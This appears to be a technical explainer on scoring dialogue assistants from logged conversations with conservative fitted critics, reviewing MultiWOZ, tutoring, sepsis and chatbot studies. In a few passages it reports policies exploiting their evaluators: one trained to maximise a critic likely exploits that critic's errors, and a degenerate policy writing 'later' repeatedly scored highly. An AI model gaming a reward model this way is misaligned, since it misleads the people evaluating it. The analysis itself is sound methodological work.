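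For evaluation, the retailer could instead use the target policy as $\mu$, but the size of the penalty would still depend on the unit of action. Suppose that at every token the old assistant chooses between two options with equal probability, and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.04 per token, or 12 over six replies of 50 tokens. If each whole reply is one action, the probability ratios of its tokens multiply, and the divergence is about 6.1 per reply, or 37 in total. With $\alpha=0.01$, the penalty lowers the estimate by 12 percentage points at the token level and 37 at the reply level.

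### Penalising whole replies

No critic can sum over every possible reply, and the full sum would be of little use for success rates anyway. Because success rates lie between 0 and 1, $e^{Q}$ varies by a factor of at most 2.7, so $\mu$ would be spread almost evenly over about $10^{235}$ strings, nearly all of them gibberish. A plausible but unlogged reply, such as an offer of store credit, would receive almost none of the penalty. The critic therefore has to use a sample of replies, and where the sample comes from determines which replies lose value.

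Verma and colleagues add the log-sum-exp penalty to their bargaining agent in a variant called CHAI-CQL, which is otherwise the same as CHAI-prop. The five replies that CHAI-prop proposes for each logged transition are also a natural sample for computing the penalty.

The penalty is weak when the proposals imitate the logs and the values are success rates, which lie between 0 and 1. In the example with $c$ and $r$, sampling from the old assistant and weighting by $e^{Q}$ makes $r$ only about 1.3 times as likely as in the logs, so $\alpha=0.1$ lowers its value by about 0.03. CHAI's rewards have a much wider range, from −20 to about 10, so the exponential gives far more weight to high scores. Rescaling the rewards therefore changes both the size of the penalty and which replies it affects.

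Kumar and colleagues tried a similar weighting in which the starting distribution is the previous version of the policy. This weighting trained more steadily than the ordinary log-sum-exp on tasks with a simulated robotic hand, because the hand's many joints made the sampled estimate of the log-sum-exp noisy. It usually did worse on mazes.

To estimate a lower bound for a given assistant, the sample should come from that assistant. With $m$ of its replies, $\tilde a_{i1},\dots,\tilde a_{im}$, to each logged transcript $s_i$, the loss becomes

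$$L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\tfrac12\left(y_i-Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\right)^2+\alpha\left(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}Q_\theta(s_i,\tilde a_{ij})-Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\right)\right]$$

The retailer already has eight of the new assistant's replies for each of the 60,000 logged states, so it doesn't need to generate more. Training takes more computation, because the critic must now learn from those replies as well as score them. Using all eight raises the number of training examples per round from 60,000 to 540,000, while drawing one at random for each state raises it to 120,000.

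The result is only as reliable as the critic's generalisation. If the critic represents store credit and refunds almost identically, it cannot lower the value of one without lowering the other, and the logged refunds will keep both values from falling. A critic that distinguishes every transcript can lower the value of each unlogged reply to zero. Neither behaviour measures how customers would respond to store credit, and the retailer cannot tell from the training loss where its critic lies between the two.

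### Taking the lowest of several critics

Another form of pessimism uses the lowest of several scores, as ILQL does with its two Q heads and Jaques and colleagues did with repeated passes through one network. Unlike the CQL penalty, this reduction depends on how much the scores differ. It can therefore lower the value of a common wording with noisy outcomes more than that of an unfamiliar reply to which all the critics give similar scores.

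If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lower of two scores is too low by 0.028 on average, and the lowest of twenty by 0.093. Taking the minimum inside the Bellman target repeats this reduction at every turn. Over six turns, two critics with new errors at each turn could lower the estimate by about 0.17. Fitting each critic separately and taking the lowest final estimate applies the reduction only once.

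Neither version helps if all the critics overvalue the same reply, as they might with reply E. The two Q heads used by Snell and colleagues start from different random weights but use the same language model's representation, which makes shared errors more likely. Passes through a single network have even more in common than these two heads do.

In Kumar and colleagues' tests on the hopping robot, the minimum of twenty critics still overestimated returns by about 24,000, 2,500 and 885,000 on the three datasets. The retailer should expect much smaller errors for a fixed assistant, because each policy in these tests was trained to maximise the ensemble's score, and that training could favour actions that all twenty critics overvalued.

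### Calibrated values and a mixture of policies

Calibrated Q-learning tries to prevent excess pessimism by stopping the penalty at a reference value, usually the value of the behaviour policy. In the part of the penalty that lowers values, it replaces $Q(s,a)$ with

$$\max\left(Q(s,a),\,V^{\pi_b}(s)\right)$$

The calibrated penalty stops lowering a reply's score once the score falls to the old assistant's average value. The method therefore needs an estimate of that value, which can be computed from the logs. It is meant to give an agent sensible starting values before it continues learning from live experience.

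This kind of calibration does not make the scores match observed success rates. In the example with $c$ and $r$ at $\alpha=0.1$, the policy that always gives $r$ and the policy that always gives $c$ both score 0.53, the value of the old assistant, although their true values are 0.80 and 0.50 respectively. The stopping point prevents a score of −0.10 for the better policy, but it also hides that the other policy is worse than the old assistant, and missing this is the error a retailer most wants to avoid.

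Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce pessimism by relying more on logged continuations. Conservative Peng's Q(λ) keeps the CQL penalty but replaces the one-turn Bellman target with a weighted average of longer ones. A three-turn target, for example, sums the rewards from three logged turns before using the critic's value for the target policy's next reply. The parameter $\lambda$ ranges from 0 to 1, and higher values give more weight to longer targets.

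Without the penalty, the resulting values are those of a policy that uses the old assistant with probability $\lambda$ and the target policy with probability $1-\lambda$ at each turn. Suppose again that the old assistant makes a fatal mistake in 10% of its replies and the new one in 5%. With $\lambda=0.5$, the mixture makes a fatal mistake in 7.5% of its replies, so over six turns it succeeds 63% of the time, compared with 74% for the new assistant. The difference can be much larger for a strategy that works only if the same assistant follows it throughout. Two equally good assistants could then receive different scores because interruptions harm one strategy more than the other.

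The lower bound Kim and Oh prove also applies to the mixture. They show that the learned mixture performs at least as well as the behaviour policy, and their method worked over a wide range of $\alpha$ in robot-control benchmarks. These properties are useful for improving a policy, but for evaluation the method replaces some extrapolation error with a known bias towards the old assistant.

### A simpler penalty for dialogue acts

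If the action is a dialogue act, the critic can score every option and penalise the highest score directly. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Hierarchical Dialogue Policy Learning for Legal Inquisitive Conversational Agents*, do this for an agent that questions attorneys in the manner of a US Supreme Court justice. One part of the agent judges the attorney's last answer, using nine categories such as an evasive or incomplete response. The other chooses how to continue, for example with a probing question or a hypothetical. Both learn from court transcripts, and both add the same term to their loss:

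$$\max_{a'}Q(s,a')-Q(s,a)$$

Here $a$ is the act in the transcript. The first part lowers the score most likely to be an overestimate. The second raises the score of $a$, because the first part alone would undervalue good acts that are common in the data.

This is the CQL penalty with all of $\mu$ on the highest-valued act. It is easy to compute, but a strong penalty can remove the differences between the acts' values. In the example with $c$ and $r$, any $\alpha$ of 0.03 or more lowers $r$ and raises $c$ until they meet at 0.53, so every policy gets the same score. The justice agent only needs to choose a suitable next act, and its designers can judge the questions it produces, whereas an evaluator has only the scores.

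### Are these methods too pessimistic for dialogue?

*Grounded in Reality* argues that conservative penalties such as CQL are often complex to tune and can be overly pessimistic. For each turn of a logged consultation, the paper uses a language model to identify what information the expert went on to obtain, rather than estimating long-term values. The agent earns a reward for asking about that information, or for stopping when none remains.

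The experiments do not test the objection, because they include no CQL or IQL critic. They compare this method with prompting, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. The method worked well for its purpose, raising a 7-billion-parameter model's share of precisely targeted questions from 13% to 41%. But that share measures agreement with what experts asked about, not how well a conservative critic would have done on the same data.

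Other studies provide better evidence for the tuning problem. Snell and colleagues found in early experiments that generating text from conservatively trained values alone required careful tuning of $\alpha$. Combining the values with an imitation model largely solved this, and an arbitrary small $\alpha$ below 1 then typically worked. Kim and Oh also describe CQL's performance as highly sensitive to $\alpha$, citing three earlier studies. So the objection is plausible for training dialogue agents, though a well-designed system can reduce the problem.

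Tuning $\alpha$ is harder in evaluation than in training. Engineers who train a policy can try several values and test the resulting agents, as they could with the conservatively trained tutor in the next section. They can also use an imitation model to steer the agent away from strange replies. A retailer estimating its assistant's success rate has no live result to tune against, and it cannot change the assistant's replies without changing what it is evaluating. Choosing the $\alpha$ that gives the most believable score would defeat the purpose of a bound.

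Pessimism is a serious fault if the score is meant to estimate the success rate, but a cautious retailer may accept it if the score is meant as a lower bound. Rewarding a policy for matching the expert's next questions avoids value functions, but it is not an alternative here because that reward does not estimate how often customers would get their problems solved.

### Decisions that a lower bound can support

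Suppose the old assistant solves 62% of problems and the retailer will deploy a new one only if the logs show that it is at least as good. A lower bound of 66% on the new assistant's success rate supports deployment if the conditions behind the bound hold. A lower bound of 55% supports keeping the old assistant for now, but it does not show that the new one is worse, since its true success rate could still be 75%. The retailer might reasonably run a small trial instead of abandoning the new assistant.

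Comparing two candidates by their lower bounds is biased against the one that differs more from the old assistant. If candidate A has a lower bound of 64% and candidate B has a lower bound of 58%, B may still be better. Ruling that out requires an upper bound for B of at most 64%.

The same method can give an upper bound on the success rate if the retailer fits a second critic to failures, with a reward of 1 for an unsolved problem, and subtracts the lower bound on the failure rate from 1. For the 50–50 policy with $c$ and $r$, $\alpha=0.1$ gives a failure rate of at least $0.35-0.178=0.172$, so the success rate is between 0.47 and 0.83. The old assistant's 0.53 lies inside that range, so the bounds don't show which policy is better. With $\alpha=0.05$, the range is 0.56 to 0.74, and the new policy is ahead. The narrower range is justified only if an $\alpha$ of 0.05 still covers the sampling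 error and the critic's errors on unfamiliar replies. The logs can help the retailer estimate the sampling error, but they contain no customer responses to new replies, so they can't be used to check the critic's values for those replies.

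## Two studies that scored dialogue policies with fitted critics

A live trial can show whether a critic is right about replies that no customer has answered, but logs can't. Lubis and colleagues fitted critics to recorded conversations, used them to score several dialogue systems, and then paid people to talk to four of those systems. Bora scored tutoring policies with fitted Q evaluation in *Learning Adaptive Tutor Policies for Conversational Language Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 Stanford course project that has not been peer-reviewed. Bora had no live results, and concluded that the highest score was wrong.

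### A critic for each MultiWOZ system

Lubis and colleagues trained a separate critic for each system on the 8,438 training conversations in MultiWOZ. The reward was 1 on the last turn of a conversation labeled a success in the corpus, and 0 otherwise. They used the Bellman target from fitted Q evaluation. A system's score is its critic's average value over the opening states of the 1,000 test conversations, multiplied by 100 here.

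The critic also received the user's goal, so it could assign different values to the same opening message from a customer who needs one booking and a customer who needs three.

To make the critic's estimates conservative, Lubis and colleagues ran it several times, switching off a random 30% of the units in one layer each time, and kept the lowest value. Jaques and colleagues also kept the lowest value from several runs during training.

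The loss also penalizes departures from the corpus, but the researchers set this penalty to zero for systems that choose words instead of latent vectors. As printed, the penalty does not depend on the critic's parameters, so it should not change the fit. But if the code includes it in the Bellman target, the two types of system were scored slightly differently.

### Scores beside the verdicts of paid users

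Four of the systems could hold live conversations: AuGPT, LAVA_kl, LAVA+PLAS and HDSA. The first two appeared in the earlier replay example. LAVA+PLAS is a version of LAVA that Lubis and colleagues trained offline with a critic. HDSA predicts a dialogue act and then writes a reply to match it. Its "gold" version takes the correct act from the corpus, so it can't hold live conversations. In the live trial, each system had 400 conversations. Each user received a random goal and reported whether the system had fulfilled it.

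| System | Critic's score | Success on the replayed corpus | Success with a simulated user | Success with paid users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 52.68 | 82.30% | – | – |
| AuGPT | 52.45 | 67.20% | 83.30% | 90.75% |
| LAVA+PLAS | 51.76 | 73.40% | 45.30% | 63.00% |
| HDSA (gold) | 49.89 | 82.50% | – | – |
| HDSA (predicted) | 49.00 | 74.50% | 25.90% | 55.25% |
| LAVA_kl | 48.95 | 94.80% | 40.00% | 63.25% |

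The correlation with success among paid users was 0.755 for the critic, 0.343 for BLEU (a measure of word overlap with the reference reply), and −0.460 for the replayed corpus. (The paper's table of correlations is headed "Fleiss' Kappa", but the values are Pearson correlations.) BLEU ranked HDSA first, while the critic ranked it near the bottom, so the critic was not simply scoring replies by how closely they resembled the human operator's.

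Lubis and colleagues call the critic's correlation strong, but it is based on only four systems. Even if the critic's scores were unrelated to success among paid users, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about a quarter of the time with four systems. Most of the result depends on AuGPT. Without it, the critic's correlation falls to 0.46 and the corpus measure's rises to 0.48. The study therefore shows that the critic identified one much better system that the corpus measure had ranked last. There is no evidence that the critic was the better measure among the other three.

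The sizes of the differences are even less informative. The critic scored AuGPT 0.69 points above LAVA+PLAS, but paid users found a gap of nearly 28 percentage points. It scored LAVA+PLAS 2.81 points above LAVA_kl, but paid users found almost no difference. All six scores lie within four points, so a retailer choosing between two systems could not tell from the gap in scores whether customers would notice a difference.

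A simulated user gave much better results, with success rates that correlated at 0.991 with those of paid users, again across only four systems. Unlike the critic, the simulator answers each system's own replies for a whole conversation. Lubis and colleagues prefer the critic for frequent use during development because it runs much faster and does not require a new simulator for every domain.

The live trial tested the error-prone request tracker as well as the policies, since every system except AuGPT relied on it. Both paid and simulated users experienced its mistakes, but the critics scored the systems on the corpus. Some of the disagreement between the critics and the paid users may therefore come from the tracker.

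### Why the scores are not success rates

The human operators scored 52.68 with the critic, although their success rate on the corpus measure was 82.30%. A discount factor below 1 would lower the value of an opening reply, because the reward comes several turns later. Taking the lowest estimate from several runs would lower it further, especially if that minimum is also used in the Bellman target at every turn.

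Discounting cannot explain low values at the end of a conversation, when the reward is immediate. In an example from Lubis and colleagues, LAVA_kl's last reply wishes the user a great day after both bookings are complete, and the critic values it at 0.416. Nothing in the transcript suggests that the human operator's conversation failed, though it might have been labelled a failure.

They present the same example as evidence that the critic detects replies that do not fit the context, because its values fall from 0.473 to 0.416 over the conversation. However, the values were already falling before LAVA_kl announced a booking at a hotel the user had not yet agreed to. That announcement scored 0.4461, barely below the previous reply's 0.4478, and the largest drop came one turn later. The example also gives no values for the human operator's replies in the same states, so the decline could reflect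 the conversation's progress rather than LAVA_kl's mistakes.

### Intervals that leave out the critic's own error

The reported 95% intervals are narrow, from ±0.02 points for the human operators and AuGPT to ±0.09 for HDSA. Lubis and colleagues conclude that most differences between systems are statistically significant.

These intervals almost certainly leave out the error in fitting the critic. Even an average of 8,438 success labels, with a success rate of 82.30%, would have an interval of about ±0.8 points, which is 40 times as wide as ±0.02. The widths more plausibly reflect how much one fitted critic's scores vary across the test conversations. If so, the scores for the human operators' opening states have a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points. The critic would then have given nearly the same value to every user, although some goals must be much harder to fulfil than others.

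The researchers report one score for each system. They could have measured the error from fitting the critics by refitting each one with different random seeds and on resampled conversations. If refitting changed the scores by a point or two, several of the differences in the table could disappear.

### A system trained with a similar critic

Lubis and colleagues trained LAVA+PLAS to maximise the values of a critic that had the same design as the evaluation critic and was fitted to the same corpus. The two critics are likely to share errors, and the policy had been trained to exploit the errors of the first. This would explain why the evaluation critic scored LAVA+PLAS higher than LAVA_kl, while paid users rated the two as equally successful.

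Another explanation is that LAVA+PLAS is the better policy on the corpus and that tracking mistakes hid its advantage in live use. Its training kept it close to the human operators' replies, while LAVA_kl had learned to maximise the corpus success rate. The simulated-user results give this explanation some support, since LAVA+PLAS succeeded 45.30% of the time and LAVA_kl 40.00%. A critic trained on a different set of conversations would help distinguish the two explanations.

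AuGPT is a fairer test of the critic because its developers trained it without this critic, and the critic still ranked it first among the deployable systems. This is the study's best evidence that a fitted critic can identify a good dialogue policy using another policy's logs.

### Tutoring policies scored from 503 sessions

Bora used logs of 10,222 tutor turns across 503 sessions from a language-tutoring product. A policy chooses one of eight teaching moves, such as asking a follow-up question or giving an example, and a language model turns the move into a sentence. The state is an embedding of the last six turns.

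The reward for a tutor turn depends on the student's next message. It is −1 if the student doesn't reply and 1 if they do. A reply adds 0.5 for reaching each of 5, 15 and 30 words, for a maximum reward of 2.5, and loses 0.25 if it has only one or two words. If the session ended early, its last tutor turn loses another point. Bora also tried a simpler reward that ignores the length of the reply. The discount factor was 0.99 for both.

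Bora compared three trained policies and two simple ones. The trained policies come from IQL, CQL and behaviour cloning, which imitates the logged tutors. One simple policy always asks a follow-up question, and the other chooses among the eight moves at random.

| Policy | Score with full reward | Score with simpler reward |
|---|---|---|
| Logged tutors (observed return) | 26.55 | 16.21 |
| Always ask a follow-up question | 26.17 | – |
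| IQL | 24.72 | 14.54 |
| Behaviour cloning | 24.30 | 14.67 |
| CQL | 41.97 | 19.90 |
| Random move | 9.94 | – |

The random policy's low score is plausible because one of its eight moves ends the conversation. The score also shows that a policy can differ greatly from the logged behavior without receiving a high score.

The behaviour-cloning policy should behave much like the tutors, yet its score is 2.25 points below their observed return. Imperfect imitation may explain part of this. The evaluation critic may also have had too little training, because its target network moved by only 0.5% at each of 6,000 steps, or roughly 30 complete refreshes. Sessions with more than 30 tutor turns would need more refreshes. Too little training would tend to make scores too low, so it can't explain CQL's score of 41.97.

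### Is the highest tutoring score inflated?

CQL's score is 58% above the tutors' observed return, and Bora argues that the gain comes from an error in the evaluation. This conclusion is probably right, but the arguments for it are weaker than they look.

Bora points out that CQL's overall mix of moves is close to the tutors'. Follow-up questions fell from 73% to 62% of moves and examples rose from 14% to 22%, so the mix shifted by only about 11 percentage points. Bora reasons that such a small change in behaviour cannot produce such a large change in value.

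However, overall shares can hide changes within individual states. Suppose tutors give examples to half their confused students and half their confident ones. A policy that gives examples to every confused student and no confident ones uses the same number of examples but makes a different choice for half the students. Given the shares Bora reports, CQL could be choosing a different move from the tutors on 11% to 65% of turns. The effects can also build up, since a better move early in a session may keep the student talking for many more turns.

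Bora also varied how strictly the policy followed the CQL critic. The policy chose each move with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/T}$, where the temperature $T$ sets how random the choice is. At a low temperature, the policy almost always makes the move with the highest value.

| Temperature | Fitted Q evaluation score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.34 |
| 0.5 | 41.31 |
| 1.0 | 39.98 |
| 2.0 | 33.75 |
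| 5.0 | 22.34 |

According to Bora, a genuine gain would not vary with temperature. But a genuine gain would vary too. If two moves are truly worth 30 and 20 and the critic knows this, a policy at temperature 5 makes the better one 88% of the time, for an average of 28.8. At temperature 0.1 it makes the better one almost every time, for an average of 30. For any fixed set of values, with $\beta=1/T$,

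$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]=\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\ge 0$$

The average value therefore rises as the temperature falls, whether the values are right or wrong. Bora fitted a new evaluation critic at each temperature, so the formula does not apply exactly, but the average is still likely to rise if those critics broadly agree with the CQL critic.

Bora describes the policy at temperature 5 as near-uniform and its score as roughly equal to the tutors' return. A uniform policy scored only 9.94, so the policy at temperature 5 must still strongly favour some moves. Its score also isn't evidence that the evaluation is calibrated, because the tutors' choices are far from uniform.

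The policy that always asks a follow-up question is a more useful control. It is deterministic, and its score of 26.17 is close to the tutors' return, so determinism alone does not inflate the estimate. The logs contain 7,469 follow-up questions, which gives the critic plenty of evidence about them. Bora concludes that CQL's score is inflated because CQL commits to moves with less support in the logs.

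The control also rules out one simple way the gain could be real, which is that replacing praise with questions lengthens sessions. Praise such as "good job" makes up only 5% of the tutors' moves but about 30% of the turns that students left unanswered. Always asking questions removes all praise, yet the critic predicts no improvement from it. Tutors may offer praise when a lesson is about to end anyway.

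However, the control does not show that CQL's moves have poor support. CQL mainly added examples, which is the second most common move in the logs (1,445 instances). Examples may be rare in the states where CQL gives them, but Bora does not report coverage by state. The control's true value is also unknown, so 26.17 might be too high or too low.

The reward scale provides stronger evidence of inflation. An average session has 20.3 tutor turns, and if every turn earned the maximum of 2.5, the discounted total would be

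$$2.5\times\frac{1-0.99^{20.3}}{1-0.99}\approx46$$

CQL's score is 91% of this ceiling, while the tutors' return is 58%. To reach its score at the average session length, CQL would have to earn about 2.27 points per turn. Even if no student stayed silent and every reply had at least 15 words, more than half of the replies would need at least 30. In the logs, student replies averaged 17.6 words after follow-up questions and 8.9 after examples, which CQL uses more often than the tutors do.

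The ceiling is approximate because a better tutor might hold students' attention for longer. At the tutors' average reward per turn, reaching a score of 41.97 would take about 34 turns per session. Some sessions are marked as ending early, which suggests that lessons have a planned end and could not easily become two-thirds longer.

With the simpler reward, CQL's 19.90 is above the corresponding ceiling of about 18.5. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 22-turn sessions without silences would be enough to reach 19.90.

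CQL's scores had a standard deviation of 3.62 across five random seeds, compared with 0.69 to 1.36 for the other policies, which also suggests that its score is unreliable. Bora describes no held-out sessions, so the policies and their evaluation critics apparently learned from the same 503 sessions. They also all used the same embedding, which would make shared errors more likely.

The evidence makes a large overestimate likely, but nobody measured how well any of these policies teaches real students. CQL might be worse than the tutors, equal to them, or somewhat better. Bora trusts the scores for IQL and behaviour cloning because they are near the tutors' return. This is reasonable evidence that the evaluation works for familiar behaviour, since policies that act much like the tutors should score near them. But a general rule of accepting only scores near the tutors' return would reject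 every real improvement.

### Conservative training and conservative evaluation

Bora trained the CQL policy with a penalty on highly valued moves, but the penalty did not carry over to the evaluation. Bora discarded the CQL critic's values and used fitted Q evaluation to train a new critic for the finished policy, without a penalty. Bora notes that a conservative learning method does not necessarily give trustworthy evaluations.

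Suppose the retailer's logs contain a common reply 90 times, with 45 successes, and a rare reply 10 times, with 8 successes. Both replies truly succeed half the time, so the rare reply's higher success rate is due to chance. A conservative critic applies its whole penalty, of strength 0.02, to whichever reply has the higher value. This lowers the rare reply's value from 0.80 to 0.62 and raises the common reply's from 0.50 to 0.52, so the trained policy still chooses the rare reply. Plain fitted Q evaluation on the same logs then estimates the policy's value as 0.80, although the true value is 0.50.

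If the evaluation critic used the same penalty, it would return 0.62, which is closer to the true value but still too high. Bringing the score down to 0.50 would take a penalty of about 0.033. With a penalty that strong during training, the policy would have chosen the common reply. A penalty too weak to prevent a bad choice in training can therefore also be too weak to produce a lower bound in evaluation.

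Engineers can make the two decisions separately. Lubis and colleagues used the lowest of several critic runs to evaluate every system, however it had been trained, so their evaluation was cautious even for AuGPT, which involved no offline reinforcement learning. The MultiWOZ scores seem too low and Bora's highest score too high, as one would expect from these choices, although differences in reward and data could also contribute.

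*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* also trains a treatment policy with conservative Q-learning (CQL) and scores it using fitted Q evaluation without a penalty. The researchers set aside 20% of their records for validation and also tested the policy on a separate patient database. Using separate records prevents chance patterns in the training data from inflating the score, but those records may still contain few of the treatments the policy prefers.

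They also grouped patients by estimated value and compared the groups' survival rates. They estimated these values with SARSA, which evaluates the clinicians' decisions. Good agreement with survival would therefore show that the values describe existing treatment well, but not that the new policy's score is accurate.

### Recent comparisons with live results

Studies that compare a fitted critic's scores with real outcomes in dialogue appear to be rare. Apart from Lubis and colleagues' work, the main example is Jiang and colleagues' study of their estimator, ENIGMA. Much recent work avoids the problem by collecting new conversations. *Iterative Policy Optimization* describes the repeated Bellman updates of fitted Q evaluation as computationally demanding and potentially unstable for language models, which is one reason it relies on each policy's own logs.

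The closest recent comparison with real users is a study of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict 39 signals of user behaviour, such as agreeing with the assistant or returning within a week. The model learns directly from what users did next in the logs, so it has no Bellman target for a new policy. To evaluate a new policy, the researchers let it talk to a simulated user and scored the result. Most of the researchers work for the company that develops Ash.

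They compared the predicted changes with actual seven-day return rates for 43 pairs of chatbot strategies from 16 live experiments. The correlation was 0.452. The predicted direction was correct for 65.1% of the pairs, which was not clearly better than chance. Several pairs came from the same experiment, so the 43 pairs provide less evidence than 43 independent comparisons would.

Agreement rose to 85.7% among the 14 pairs where both the simulated and the live change were statistically significant. A team could not use this filter before a launch because it depends on the live result, so the more relevant figure is 71.9%, for the 32 pairs with a significant change in simulation. Zhu and colleagues conclude that their predictions can help rank strategies but cannot estimate the size of a change.

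A separate model, trained to predict whether users would return, scored one broken policy highly. In a sample of that policy's simulated conversations, 69.9% of the words it wrote were "later". The model predicted that this policy would raise the return rate by 7.01 percentage points compared with random selection among candidate replies, a larger gain than it predicted for several policies that wrote normally. The researchers found the problem by reading transcripts and chose a different policy for the live test. That policy raised the seven-day return rate by 2.60 points over the existing chatbot, with about 6,700 users in each group. The live test showed that one carefully selected policy was an improvement, but it did not test the scores of the policies they did not launch.

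*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) also compares predictions made before launch with later live experiments. A classifier scores each candidate system's behaviour on a fixed set of tests, and the study checks whether those scores agree with the direction of the live effect. The classifier does not estimate a Q-function, so the results concern a different kind of evaluator.

In simulations, researchers can calculate a policy's true value and compare it with the estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports an economic experiment in which the correlation between fitted Q evaluation's scores and the true values varied with the source of the logs. The correlation was −0.33 with logs from a single existing policy, −0.04 with logs from a policy that randomised its actions, and 0.70 with logs from a mixture of past policies.

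Randomising the actions did not help enough. The logs still missed most of the states that the best policy would reach, so the estimate for that policy was 0.23 reward units too low, a large error given that the candidates' true values spanned only 0.34. The mixture of past policies covered those states much better. If the same holds for conversations, the retailer would learn more from the logs of several past assistants with different strategies than from as many conversations with one assistant that sometimes varies its replies at random.

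## Checking an estimate and combining it with other methods

The retailer can't measure a score's error without a live trial, but it can run checks that many bad scores fail. It should start by looking for coding errors, which would make the results of later checks meaningless.

### Score the old assistant first

The retailer knows that the old assistant solves 62% of problems, so it should first run the whole evaluation on that assistant. It samples the old assistant's replies at each next state, uses them in the Bellman target, and compares the final score with 62%. The sampling error of the logged rate is only about half a percentage point, so a score of 55% would point to a fault. Common faults are too few rounds, a discount factor left at 0.99, missing end-of-conversation markers, and code that takes a maximum instead of an average. If human staff wrote the logged replies, the evaluator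 can use their next replies from the log instead of sampling, but this leaves the sampling code untested.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports enough figures to apply this check to its evaluation of a policy that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis patients. The reward is 1 if the patient survives and −1 if not. About 15% of patients died, and each stay had about ten treatment decisions, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the clinicians' average return was about 0.64. Fitted Q evaluation gave 0.567 for a model of the clinicians' behaviour, which is about 0.07 lower. The error could come from the critics or from the behaviour model, and it is more than half as large as the 0.118 improvement that fitted Q evaluation predicts for the new policy.

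Passing this check is only weak evidence that the critic's estimate for a different assistant is accurate. In the earlier clarifying-question example, the critic greatly overestimated an assistant that always asks two questions. The same critic would correctly score the old assistant at 50.0%, because that assistant asks at most one question, so the error halves at each turn instead of doubling.

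### Score policies with known outcomes

For a harder test, the retailer can leave an earlier version of the assistant out of the logs, score that version from the remaining conversations, and compare the score with its live success rate. Jiang and colleagues tested their evaluator this way on 24 flight-booking agents, scoring each from conversations with the other 23.

A team without earlier versions can create worse versions of the new assistant, for example by replacing a share of its replies with random ones. The team won't know each version's exact success rate, but it will usually know how the versions rank. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* tests several estimators on agents that take a random action 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time.

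An estimator can pass this test for the wrong reason. Under the protocol that the paper started from, the value of an agent with a share $\varepsilon$ of random actions is

$$V_\varepsilon(s)=(1-\varepsilon)\max_a Q(s,a)+\varepsilon\,\overline{Q}(s)$$

where $\overline{Q}(s)$ is the average over the available actions. The maximum is never below the average, so the score falls as $\varepsilon$ rises even if the Q-values are meaningless. Fitted Q evaluation ranked the agents almost perfectly under this protocol, with a correlation of about 0.9 in every setting. When the researchers trained a separate critic for each value of $\varepsilon$, the average correlation fell to 0.10.

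Tests on known policies can show whether an evaluator handles the kinds of change found in those policies. If no earlier version of the assistant offered store credit, the tests provide no evidence about how accurately the evaluator would score one that does.

### Keep training and evaluation data apart

Choosing a reply and scoring it on separate data prevents the error in the earlier example, where the same eight sessions were used for both. The retailer should split its logs by customer, because otherwise someone who writes twice about one parcel could appear in both parts. No later check can reliably detect a failure to keep the parts separate, so an evaluator has to ask which conversations the engineers used.

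Pei and colleagues trained their models on 4,043 patients, used 450 for validation and kept 500 for testing. Their evaluation critics were separate from the critic that selects treatments, but all were trained on the same 4,043 patients. The test patients contribute only their initial states to the fitted Q score, so their outcomes do not affect it. Chance patterns in the training data could therefore have influenced both the policy's choices and its score.

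### Measure how far the replies depart from the logs

Next, the retailer checks how probable the new assistant's replies are under a model of the old one. This model can be the old assistant itself or a language model fine-tuned on the logs. For each logged transcript, the retailer computes the average log-probability per token of the new assistant's replies and compares it with the same average for fresh replies from the old assistant. Staff can then read the least likely replies.

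The model reads the transcript as well as the reply, so it can flag "Your refund is on its way" at turn two, even though a search for similar sentences would find hundreds of matches. It will also flag harmless paraphrases and may miss a small change in wording that alters a promise.

The probabilities also have to be for the text the user received. In one logged household task from *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, the model wrote "go to garbagecan 1.", which matched no valid command, so the surrounding software sent "go to cabinet 1" instead. If the retailer's software edits replies or fills in templates, the log should contain the final text.

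For whole conversations, the usual summary is the effective sample size. With $w_i$ as the importance weight of conversation $i$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of conversations when all weights are equal, and 1 when a single conversation has all the weight. For the policy in the sepsis study, it was 1.9 out of 500 patients. Even for a small network trained only to imitate the clinicians, it was 2.46, because slight differences at each decision multiply over a stay.

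Looking at decisions one at a time can hide this problem. For a policy that chose doses at random, fewer than 1% of the single-decision ratios fell outside the study's limits of 1/20 and 20, but the effective sample size was 1.0. A low effective sample size means importance weights are useless for whole conversations, but it does not prove the critic is wrong, since the critic may generalise well from similar replies.

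### Rule out impossible scores

An estimated success rate above 100% is wrong, whatever the other checks show. The retailer may be able to set a lower ceiling. If staff find that 8% of logged customers wanted something the shop can't provide, no assistant serving the same customers should score above 92%.

Checking that an estimate lies within the range of possible returns is most useful for linear critics and for estimates that involve importance weights. A critic with a sigmoid output always passes the basic version of this check. In the sepsis study, returns must lie between −1 and 1, but one estimator gave −1.498 for random doses and 1.136 for a policy based directly on the critic's values. An estimate of 0.9 from the same estimator would pass but could be just as unreliable.

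### Refit with new seeds and resampled sessions

Refitting the critic with different random seeds shows how much the score depends on the training run. To measure the effect of having a limited number of customers, the retailer should also use the bootstrap, which means drawing new sets of 10,000 conversations from its logs, with repeats allowed, and refitting the critic on each set. It must resample whole conversations, because treating the six turns of a conversation as independent could make the interval too narrow by a factor of up to about 2.4.

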